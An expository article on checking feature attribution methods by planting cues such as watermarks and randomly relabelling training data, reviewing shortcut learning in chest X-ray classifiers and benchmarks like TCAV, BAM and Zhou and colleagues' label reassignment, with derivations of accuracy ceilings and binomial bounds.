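# Relabelling data so that a planted cue is the only predictive information

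## Planted cues and the problem of checking an explanation

An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a text, for its importance to a neural network's prediction. Developers use these scores to check whether a network relies on the right evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a developer who trains a network to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre sees far more cancer, and it prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. A network can score well on such data by using the timestamp instead of the tissue, but it would be useless at a clinic that stamps all of its images or none of them.

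Real data can have the same fault. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of test images from these two sites, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

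Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With an equal split, a network reached an AUC of 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

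*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a network adopts a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on new pictures with the same layout cannot reveal which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned position.

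Known shortcuts in medical imaging include the scanner's manufacturer, surgical skin markings and chest drains, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), which adds that networks also exploit cues no human would notice. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer kind of system, a model that takes both images and text, when it was prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts behind the model's answers was "wiring", which picked out pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, both signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. But this finding comes from an explanation method, so it is only as reliable as that method.

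### What an attribution method computes

For an input with *d* features, an attribution method returns *d* numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines each one as the signed contribution of a feature to the prediction. Users usually read its absolute size as importance, and for images they draw the numbers as a heat map. Each number is a well-defined mathematical quantity, such as the slope of the network's output with respect to one pixel, but Zhou and colleagues question the step from that quantity to a claim about importance. Different methods start from different quantities and often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

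Ordinary data cannot settle such a disagreement, because we can only judge a heat map wrong if we already know what the network used, and then we would have little need for the heat map. The exception is when researchers suspect a particular cue and can test it by changing it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 and found that the heat maps often highlighted the laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body. They then swapped markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, the opposite swap lowered them, and both had more effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

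That is good evidence, but only about the markers. It cannot cover a cue that nobody has thought of, and many other features of an image may carry the same information as a cue. In the study by Zech and colleagues, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heat map that leaves out the metal token could therefore be correct.

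### The methods under test

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output for the predicted class changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount. It can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. In Sarpong and Commey's example, *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*), moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which makes the heat map less speckled.

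Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off by moving in a straight line from a reference input, called a baseline, to the real one. It averages each feature's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the change in that feature to get its score. The scores add up exactly to the difference in output between the two inputs, but they depend on the baseline. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1.

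GradCAM works on image networks built from convolutional layers, which produce grids of detected patterns. It takes the grids from a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds them up and keeps the positive values. This gives a coarse map, which the software enlarges to fit the image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network. It divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units of the next layer down, and so on to the input, keeping the total constant.

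LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It cuts the image into patches, blanks out random combinations of them and records the network's predictions. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the patches' scores.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It treats features as players who join one at a time, measures how much the output changes when a given feature joins, and averages that change over every possible order. The number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added feature, so practical versions approximate the average. The user must also choose what stands in for a feature that has not yet joined.

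Attention weights and rationale models are two further candidates for explaining predictions from text. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how much each word counts in an internal summary of the sentence. Very different weights can sometimes produce almost the same prediction, so the weights may not measure each word's share of importance, even though they sum to one. A rationale model has a built-in explanation. One component selects some of the words, and a classifier makes its prediction from those words alone, though it may ignore some of them.

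### Human agreement and deletion

Without ground truth, researchers have mostly relied on substitutes, such as whether an explanation agrees with human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Human ratings measure plausibility, as do comparisons with regions or words that people have marked as relevant. If a network classifies a medical scan by its timestamp, a faithful heat map will highlight the timestamp, even though a radiologist would reject that explanation.

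Measuring whether explanations help people do a task does not show whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

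The other common substitute is a deletion test, which doesn't involve people. It removes the features with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues show how this can fail, using a network that computes the OR of two features, so it outputs 1 if either is present. If both are present, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so whichever feature is removed first appears useless. The test fails here because it relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently.

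Retraining the network after each deletion has a related weakness. If the original network used feature *x*₁ and the retrained one does just as well with *x*₂, someone using the test would wrongly conclude that *x*₁ did not matter.

Deletion tests must also replace what they delete with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network and found that the ranking changed with the replacement value. They prove that this happens even with a single, unchanged linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, which favours methods that score by that product, such as Integrated Gradients. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, which favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The altered images can also look unlike anything in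 the network's training data, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

Some methods also have an advantage because they resemble the test used to evaluate them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method called Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on a deletion test that tracks the predicted probability, because it measures the effect of zeroing features. Researchers still use deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses both deletion and the reverse procedure, inserting features, and tries two kinds of replacement because the results can depend on such settings.

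### Relabelling before planting

A more direct approach is to build data in which the researcher controls what a network can use. For example, the researcher can start with X-rays that have no watermarks and toss a coin to relabel each one "cancer" or "no cancer", regardless of its old label. Zhou and colleagues call this step label reassignment. The tissue no longer predicts the label. The researcher then adds a watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer". The watermark is the planted cue, and everything else in the image is natural content.

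The researcher trains a fresh network on these images and tests it on held-out images prepared in the same way. Without using the watermark, a network should be right about half the time. (Keeping more of the old labels raises this ceiling by a calculable amount.) A network that is right 95% of the time on a large test set must therefore be using the watermark, and an attribution method should assign most of its total score to it. Sarpong and Commey make the same case for planted shortcuts in text, which provide a controlled ground truth that human annotations cannot.

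The order of the steps matters. If the researcher added watermarks to the cancer images and kept the original labels, the watermark would still predict the label perfectly, but a network could ignore it and classify the images well using the tissue.

Predictiveness, held-out accuracy and reliance are different things. Predictiveness is a property of the data. In the images that Zech and colleagues pooled, the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia before anyone had trained a network on them. Held-out accuracy is how often a trained network is right on new examples of the same kind. A network relies on a cue if changing the cue, while leaving the natural content alone, changes its prediction.

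The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues tested whether their networks relied on the markers. High accuracy is not normally evidence that a model relies on a particular cue, as the stars and moons show. Even good results at a new hospital can mislead, since one shortcut DeGrave and colleagues found, the positioning of the patient, carried over from one collection of X-rays to another. Reassigning the labels leaves the planted cue as the only way to score well, so high accuracy becomes evidence that the model relies on it.

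A model's attention to a cue is limited evidence that the cue affects its predictions. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an image network's attention heads, the components that determine which patches of an image it draws information from. One head attended more to the top-left corner, where hospitals print text, than to the centre in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Erasing the text shifted the head's attention towards the lungs. But disabling the head in a classifier trained for diagnosis changed the predicted label in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. Disabling three such heads together also produced no significant difference between the groups.

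Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network also stores the text information in other components. That may be right, but their erasure experiment measured the head's attention, not the diagnosis. They also first identified the head in a network pretrained on general images rather than X-rays. The classifier may instead have relied little on the text. If the corner text had been the only information that predicted the label, high accuracy would have ruled this out.

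## Perfect cues in data that keeps its original labels

Before Zhou and colleagues proposed label reassignment, three studies co-written by the Google researcher Been Kim had planted cues in photographs to check explanation methods. In parts of this data the cue predicted the label perfectly, but the natural content also predicted it. A network could score well by using the cue, the natural content or both, so the researchers needed a further test to find out which it had used.

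### Captions written on photographs

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which scores how a concept, such as stripes, affects a network's predictions for a whole class of images, such as zebras. The user collects pictures of the concept and random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations, the numbers in one of the network's internal layers. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

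For each zebra image, TCAV calculates how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activations move a small step along this vector. This rate is the dot product of the vector and the gradient of the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which the rate is positive.

To check the method, Kim and colleagues needed networks for which they already knew, at least roughly, what evidence the networks used. They took images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a class name into each one, replacing the correct name with another word with probability *p*, the noise level. At *p* = 0 every picture of a cab carries the word "cab", and at *p* = 0.3 about 30% of the pictures carry a wrong word. They trained four networks at different noise levels.

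Kim and colleagues then tested each network on images without captions. A network that classifies by the picture should still do well on these, while one that depends on the caption should do badly. They call the result an approximate ground truth.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, even when the captions were reliable. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became noisier. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them. Each network learned all three classes together, so a single network can rely on a cue more for one class than for another, even when the cue is equally reliable for both.

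Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. Cabs may be easier to recognise. Most of the cabs in ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train many image networks, are yellow, whereas some of its cucumber pictures also show tomatoes or carrots.

Adding noise to the captions can force a network to use the picture. Suppose the three classes are equally common and the replacement words carry no information about the class. At *p* = 0.3, a network that uses only the captions can be right at most 80% of the time, because it gets the 70% with correct captions plus a third of the remaining 30% by guessing. Any higher accuracy requires the picture. But no value of *p* forces a network to use the caption, because a picture of a cab still shows a cab even when *p* = 0. Forcing it to use the caption requires noise in the link between the picture and the label, which random reassignment adds.

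The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracies on images without captions. Kim and colleagues also showed people heat maps, which did worse because they failed to convey whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Both findings depend on the caption-free test being a good measure of what the networks used.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger dataset called BAM. They cut ten types of object, such as dogs and backpacks, from one photograph collection and pasted them at random positions into ten types of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, from another. Each object was a third to a half the size of the scene. The dataset has 1,000 images for every combination of object type and scene type, or 100,000 in total.

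Each image has two possible labels, the object and the scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. Every object appears equally often with every scene, so the scene doesn't help predict the object. The object network classified 91.1% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have used the object. This part of BAM therefore avoids competing evidence without random relabelling.

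Further tests gave consistent results. The object network's accuracy rose slightly, to 93.1%, when grey pixels replaced the scene. The scene network scored 94.0% on the full images and 95.5% on the original scenes with no object. Accuracy fell to 9.7% when Yang and Kim removed the object from the object network's images, and to 9.8% when they removed the scene from the scene network's. These drops add little evidence, since an empty bedroom contains no information about which object had been pasted into it, and any classifier would have dropped to chance.

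Yang and Kim argue that we cannot know exactly how important a feature is to a network, but we can know that it is more important to one network than to another. Their model contrast score is the average attribution to the object's pixels in the object network minus the average attribution to the same pixels in the scene network. TCAV and GradCAM had the highest scores. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient as it passes back through the network, gave similar heat maps for both networks.

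Another part of BAM does contain competing evidence. Yang and Kim made ten more sets of 10,000 images, all labelled by scene, and pasted dogs into every image of some scenes and none of the others. In the first set, only the bamboo forests have dogs, so the dog and the bamboo each predict the label "bamboo forest" perfectly. In the last set, all ten scenes have dogs, so a dog predicts nothing. Yang and Kim trained a network on each set and tested it on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

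| Scenes with dogs in training (out of 10) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bamboo forests with a dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy on bamboo forests without a dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

In the first set, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, which shows that the network was using it. But the network still recognised 78% of the forests without a dog, so the perfect cue had replaced only part of its use of the scene.

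Yang and Kim expected the dog to matter less as it appeared in more scenes, and they report that the drop in accuracy generally shrinks. The drop stays between 14 and 21 points when the dog appears in one to six scenes, then almost disappears at seven, which looks more like a step than a gradual change. A faithful attribution method should show the same step in the dog's score, so a smooth decline would be a mistake.

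Zhou and colleagues' objection applies to these dog sets. A network could ignore the dog and classify every forest by its bamboo, so neither the perfect correlation nor the 97% accuracy guarantees that the dog should get a high attribution. Evidence that it should has to come from removing the dog.

### Animals on matching backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) treated the cue as the only thing the network used. They took 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of birds, cut out each animal using the outlines supplied with the photographs, and placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They then trained a small image network on these images. A network of the same design had reached 94% accuracy on the unmodified photographs.

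The new network was right for 97% of test images that showed only sky or bamboo, and for 97% of those that showed animals on their usual backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it had learned to use the background, and its accuracy on the images without animals supports this. They did not report a test on the animals alone.

They then compared heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal one that puts all the importance on the background. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the visual structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, scored below 0.08.

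A more lenient target multiplied the ideal map by the method's own heat map for the bare background. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against this target, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. But a high score mainly shows that the heat map around the animal stays much the same whether or not the animal is there. Both targets are also zero over the animal itself, which is correct only if the network ignored it.

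Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset and tested it on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and the two together. They report high accuracy in all three cases but give no figures. The result on backgrounds alone shows that the background was enough for a correct answer, but not that the animal was irrelevant. A heat map that gave some importance to the dog might therefore be accurate, yet it would score lower against both targets.

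This matters for later work such as *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), which describes a test network modelled on the same design and compares the heat maps of several methods. In one example, Integrated Gradients highlighted both the object and the blue sky behind it, while a smoothed and squared version of the method highlighted the sky. The paper recommends the smoothed and squared version as the most promising for finding the unwanted correlation, and supports this with further tests. But if the network was using both the object and the sky, the plain Integrated Gradients map was more accurate in that example.

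A second flaw would remain even if a network gave no weight to the pixels inside the animal. Cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a network given only the bamboo around the hole could identify the dog from its outline. Zhou and colleagues point out that the ideal heat map traces this outline exactly. A network's heat map could therefore match the ideal one perfectly even if the network was recognising the dog by its shape, so the match would not prove that the animal had no influence.

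Because of the leak, a region of the image does not correspond to a single source of information. The pixels outside the dog belong to the background, but their arrangement also carries information about the dog. The leak does not affect the 97% accuracy on bare backgrounds, because those pictures had no holes in them. Zhou and colleagues note that BAM uses a similar cut-and-paste procedure. In BAM's main dataset, an object network could likewise use the scene pixels around an object's edge to detect its shape, and if it did, some attribution just outside the object would be correct.

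### Testing reliance by removing or adding the cue

Despite these problems, a researcher who keeps the original labels can still measure reliance on the cue by changing it and watching the predictions. The caption and BAM experiments both removed the cue, whereas the dog and bird experiment removed only the animals. Zhou and colleagues accept that the tests in BAM address the right question, but they object, as they do to deletion tests, that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. A network that fails on them may have relied on what the researcher removed, or it may be behaving erratically on unfamiliar input.

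The objection is much weaker when the network succeeds. Erratic behaviour is unlikely to produce high accuracy, so a network that still recognises cabs without their captions can classify by the picture. The same reasoning applies to the re-test of the dog and bird images by Zhou and colleagues, where the network did well even though animals without backgrounds are also unusual inputs.

Failures are harder to interpret, because a network may fail without the cue either because it relied on the cue or because images without it are unfamiliar. The other networks in a study can help to separate these causes. When Yang and Kim pasted dogs into all ten scenes, the network never saw a dogless picture in training, yet it recognised 93% of the dogless forests, so removing a dog does not in itself make this kind of network fail. When only the forests had dogs, the other nine scenes supplied plenty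 of dogless pictures, and only a dogless forest was new. The 19-point drop is therefore fairly good evidence that the network relied on the dog. The caption experiment is less helpful for interpreting its cucumber results, where a low score on images without captions could have either cause.

How the researcher removes the cue also matters. BAM's dogless pictures are the original photographs, with no grey patch in place of the dog. Blacking out part of an image is riskier, and Zhou and colleagues advise against using it to estimate how well a network would do without that part.

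Adding a cue to an image that lacks it is a more direct test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested networks this way after training them on data that kept its original labels. One network had to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and they added a hospital tag to the X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty. After training, they added the tag to untagged X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. The "spurious score" is the proportion of these predictions that switch to the pre-puberty group.

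This fits the definition of reliance closely, because only the tag changes and the bones stay the same. It also makes the tag conflict with the bones, whereas removing a caption leaves nothing that conflicts with the picture. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and for all three cues they tried: the tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

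An advantage of this approach is that the normal networks allow a test for false alarms, in which the cue is visible but the network is known not to use it. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods could wrongly indicate that these networks relied on the cue.

Even a perfect spurious score does not show that a network uses the cue alone. A network could add 5 points for the tag, add 2 if the bones look young and subtract 2 if they look older, then predict "pre-puberty" if the total is above zero. Adding the tag to an older hand would raise the total from −2 to 3, so the prediction would always switch and the score would be 100%. Yet the prediction would depend entirely on the bones when there is no tag, and the bones would still change the total by 4 points when there is one. The ideal heat map that Adebayo and colleagues use gives all the importance to the tag, which would be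 wrong for this network. If the researchers had first assigned the labels at random, the bones would not have helped the network predict them.

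## Random relabelling and the accuracy ceiling

Zhou and colleagues turned random relabelling into a general procedure for images, text and other data. The experiments with captions, pasted dogs and hospital tags all had to remove or add the cue to find out whether a network used it. Relabelling instead sets a calculable limit on how accurate a network can be without the cue, so a network whose accuracy on new data is clearly above that limit must be using the cue.

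### Relabelling, then planting

A researcher has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which show cancer, and tosses a weighted coin for each one. The image keeps its original label with probability *r*, the label-keeping rate, and otherwise gets the opposite label. Nothing in the image may influence the toss. With *r* = 0.8, about 400 of the 500 cancer images stay "cancer" and about 100 become "no cancer", while about 100 of the 500 images without cancer become "cancer".

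The researcher then uses each image's new label to choose a manipulation from a fixed list. Here the options are to add a watermark or leave the image alone. The label can fully determine the choice, so that every image newly labelled "cancer" gets the watermark and no other image does. The choice can also be random, with the watermark added to, say, 90% of one class and 10% of the other.

Finally, the researcher applies the chosen manipulation, which may change only a limited part of each input. The researcher applies the same steps to the training and test images, then trains a new network on the modified training images.

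With the fixed rule, 500 images have a watermark. The watermark does not match the tissue in 200 of the 1,000 images, because 100 healthy lungs have a watermark and 100 tumours have none. The new label always matches the watermark, so a network that classifies by tissue gets all 200 wrong. Such conflicts would not arise if the images had kept their original labels.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a classifier cannot see the watermark but can read the original label perfectly from the tissue. If it predicts the original label, it is right with probability *r*. If it predicts the opposite, it is right with probability 1 − *r*. It can do no better by studying the image more closely, because the coin toss depended on nothing else in it. The accuracy ceiling is therefore

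*p*\* = max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

The ceiling is lowest at *r* = 0.5, where the natural content carries no information about the new label and every classifier that ignores the cue is right half the time on average. Keeping fewer labels raises the ceiling again. At *r* = 0.1, the new label is usually the reverse of the old one, so a network can score 90% by learning the reversed rule.

The true limit is often below the ceiling, because natural content rarely identifies the original label perfectly. If the best possible classifier identifies the original label with probability *a*, it matches the new label with probability *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), provided that *r* is at least 0.5. With *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9, that is 74%, compared with a ceiling of 90%. Calculating the lower limit requires knowing *a*. The ceiling doesn't depend on *a*, so it holds even if the tissue contains signs of cancer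 that no doctor has noticed.

For more than two classes, Zhou and colleagues use a reassignment matrix, a table with one row for each original class and one column for each new class. Each entry is the probability that an example from that row's class gets that column's label, so every row sums to 1. The accuracy ceiling is the largest entry in the table. Given an image's natural content, the probability of each new label is a weighted average of the entries in that label's column, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

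This ceiling is a valid upper bound, but it can be much too high. Suppose there are three equally common classes, where examples from the first keep their label 90% of the time and examples from the other two get one of the three labels at random. The largest entry is 0.9, so the ceiling is 90%. But a classifier that knows every original class and ignores the cue can be right only 90% of the time on the first class and a third of the time on the others, or 52% overall. A network with 80% accuracy on a large test set would therefore have to be using the cue, despite being below the ceiling. A tighter limit is the average of each row's largest entry, weighted by how common the class is.

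Random labels can also be uneven. If every row of the table is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the natural content doesn't affect the new label, but a classifier can still score 70% by always choosing the most common label. So the right comparison for a network trained on random labels is the frequency of the most common label, which can be higher than the reciprocal of the number of classes.

The cue must also be reliable enough to lift a network's accuracy above the ceiling. Zhou and colleagues require only that the manipulation make the label more predictable than *p*\* for at least some inputs, which is too weak. Suppose *r* = 0.9, the two classes are equally common, and the watermark also matches the new label 90% of the time. The tissue and the watermark agree on 82% of images, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time, which is above the ceiling. When they disagree, the two labels are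 equally likely. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5, or 90%, which is no higher than the ceiling, so a network's accuracy could not show that it was using the watermark. A cue placed on every image of one class and none of the other avoids this problem, and Zhou and colleagues plant their cues this way in the same paper's bird experiments.

### The region where attribution can be correct

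The accuracy guarantee is about information, but an attribution method scores pixels or words. To connect the two, the researcher must identify every part of the input where the network could find the cue. For a single manipulation, this is the set of features whose values it changes. The full cue region, which Zhou and colleagues call the joint effective region, is the union of these sets over all the manipulations on the list, including those meant for other classes.

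Their example is a set of images with a watermark on the top edge if the label is positive and on the bottom edge if it is negative. A network could solve the task by checking only the top edge, predicting "positive" if there is a watermark and "negative" if there isn't. For a negative image, a faithful heat map of this network would highlight the blank top edge and not the watermark at the bottom. Someone who counted only the bottom edge as correct would reject an accurate explanation.

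The same applies when only one class gets a watermark. In an image without one, the network's evidence is the empty space where the watermark would have been. If the position varies from image to image, the region includes every position it could have taken. Zhou and colleagues argue that the earlier benchmarks by Yang and Kim and by Adebayo and colleagues often used only the region changed for the class in question, so they could count correct attributions as errors.

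A larger manipulated region makes the test easier to pass. The usual measure is the attribution share, the fraction of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the region. If a manipulation changes the whole image, every heat map has a share of 1. If it changes 30% of the image, a heat map made of random numbers has a share of about 0.3. The procedure therefore requires manipulations that affect only part of the input.

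### Lucky scores on small test sets

The ceiling limits expected accuracy, so a network that ignores the cue can still exceed it by luck. Zhou and colleagues bound the chance of this with the binomial distribution. For *N* test images, the chance that such a network gets at least *k* right is at most the chance of at least *k* heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*\*.

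The bird experiments tested each network on 200 images. At *r* = 0.5, a network that ignores the cue has a probability of about 0.003 of getting at least 120 right (60%) and about 10⁻⁴⁴ of getting at least 190 right (95%).

A score of 60% is weaker evidence that a network uses the cue when researchers train many networks, as they often do. If 100 networks all ignored the cue and each was tested on its own set of 200 random labels, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be about one in four. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test labels to choose the network. A threshold of 95% is far enough above chance that neither problem matters much at *r* = 0.5.

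The margin shrinks at higher values of *r*. With *r* = 0.9, the ceiling is 90%, and a network that reads the original label perfectly has about a 0.008 probability of scoring 95% or more on 200 images. On 2,000 images, that probability falls below 10⁻¹⁵. An experiment that keeps most of the original labels therefore needs a much larger test set.

### How many predictions depend on the cue

A network whose accuracy exceeds the ceiling must use the cue for some of its predictions. Zhou and colleagues do not calculate how many, but a short argument gives a minimum.

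Suppose that *r* = 0.5 and that the watermark appears on exactly the images with the positive label. The watermark is then itself the result of a fair coin toss, independent of the natural content. Now imagine showing the network each test image twice, once with the watermark and once without. There are three possibilities:

- The prediction follows the cue: it is positive with the watermark and negative without it.
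- The prediction opposes the cue: it is negative with the watermark and positive without it.
- The prediction ignores the cue and is the same both times.

Let *F*, *O* and *I* be the shares of images in these groups, so that *F* + *O* + *I* = 1. The network is always right on images where its prediction follows the cue and always wrong where it opposes it. Where it ignores the cue, it is right half the time, because the label is a coin toss. Its expected accuracy is therefore *p* = *F* + *I*/2. Replacing *I* with 1 − *F* − *O* gives

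*F* − *O* = 2*p* − 1.

At *p* = 0.95 the difference is 0.9, so at least 90% of predictions must follow the cue, and at least that many change when the researcher flips it. The possibilities range from 90% following the cue and 10% ignoring it to 95% following it and 5% opposing it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

In this formula, *p* is the accuracy the network would have on an unlimited supply of test images. A network that gets 190 out of 200 right could plausibly have a true accuracy of only 91%, which would lower the guaranteed minimum to 82%.

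Zhou and colleagues deal with imperfect accuracy in a footnote. They accept that features outside the region may "distract" a network with over 95% accuracy, but say that this accounts for "at most 5% of errors" and that the accuracy comes solely from the cue. The 5% presumably refers to the share of images the network gets wrong. Since guessing is right half the time, a network with 95% accuracy could be ignoring the cue on up to 10% of images, and up to 5 of its 95 percentage points could be luck. The difference is small at this accuracy but grows as accuracy falls. For example, a network with 80% accuracy may ignore the cue on 40% of images.

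The argument is a special case of a result in causal inference. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability that an outcome would occur with a possible cause and would not occur without it. Frequencies cannot reveal this probability exactly, because nobody observes the same case both with and without the cause. If nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, however, the probability is at least

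P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause).

It is at most the smaller of P(outcome | cause) and P(no outcome | no cause). Tian and Pearl prove that tightening these limits requires further assumptions.

In the X-ray example, the cause is the watermark and the outcome is a prediction of "cancer". The coin toss ensures that nothing else influences both the watermark and the prediction. If the network predicts cancer for 95% of images with the watermark and 5% of those without, between 90% and 95% of its predictions follow the cue. If the figures are 100% and 10%, overall accuracy is still 95%, but exactly 90% of predictions follow the cue, 10% ignore it and none oppose it. Reporting accuracy separately for the two classes can therefore narrow the range without further testing.

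The researcher can also measure the three shares directly, by testing each image with and without the watermark. This comparison avoids a problem that Zhou and colleagues pointed out with the removal tests in BAM, the dataset of pasted objects, where a network might fail simply because the altered images differed from its training data. After relabelling at *r* = 0.5, tumours and healthy lungs both appear with and without watermarks, so adding or removing a watermark leaves an X-ray just as typical of the data as it was before.

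*F* also has a minimum at higher values of *r*, as long as the cue still matches the new label perfectly. On images where the network ignores the cue, it is now right with probability at most *p*\*. Its accuracy *p* therefore cannot exceed *F* + *p*\*(1 − *F*), so *F* is at least (*p* − *p*\*)/(1 − *p*\*).

| Label-keeping rate *r* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
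| Accuracy ceiling (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Approximate chance of scoring 95% or more on 200 images without the cue, at most | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.008 | 1 |
| Minimum share of predictions that follow the cue at 95% accuracy (%) | 90 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Minimum share at 99% accuracy (%) | 98 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 95 | 90 | 0 |

The last column describes data that keeps its original labels, such as the dog and bird images, where even 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network follows the cue for any image. Relabelling even a small part of the data makes a large difference. At *r* = 0.9, a network with 99% accuracy must follow the cue for at least 90% of images.

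None of these figures translates directly into an attribution share, because a network can follow the cue every time while the natural content still affects its output. Suppose a network adds 5 points if there is a watermark and subtracts 5 if there isn't, adds or subtracts up to 4 for the tissue, and predicts "cancer" if the total is above zero. The tissue never changes a prediction, and accuracy is 100%. For an image where the tissue contributes 4 points, a method that reported the contributions exactly would give the cue region a share of 5/9, or 56%, whereas Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 1 for a nearly perfect network at *r* = 0.5.

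Training does little to encourage this behaviour, since the tissue cannot help the network with new images. A share of 0.95 or somewhat lower might still be correct, but a share near that of a random heat map is much harder to justify when nearly all predictions depend on the cue.

### What the held-out data must satisfy

Each held-out image needs its own coin toss. Suppose a researcher relabels patients instead of images, and the test set holds five X-rays from each of 40 patients. The labels of all 200 images then depend on only 40 tosses. A network that ignored the watermark and gave every image of a patient the same prediction could score 95% by guessing 38 patients correctly by chance. The probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is tiny but much higher than the 10⁻⁴⁴ for 200 separate tosses.

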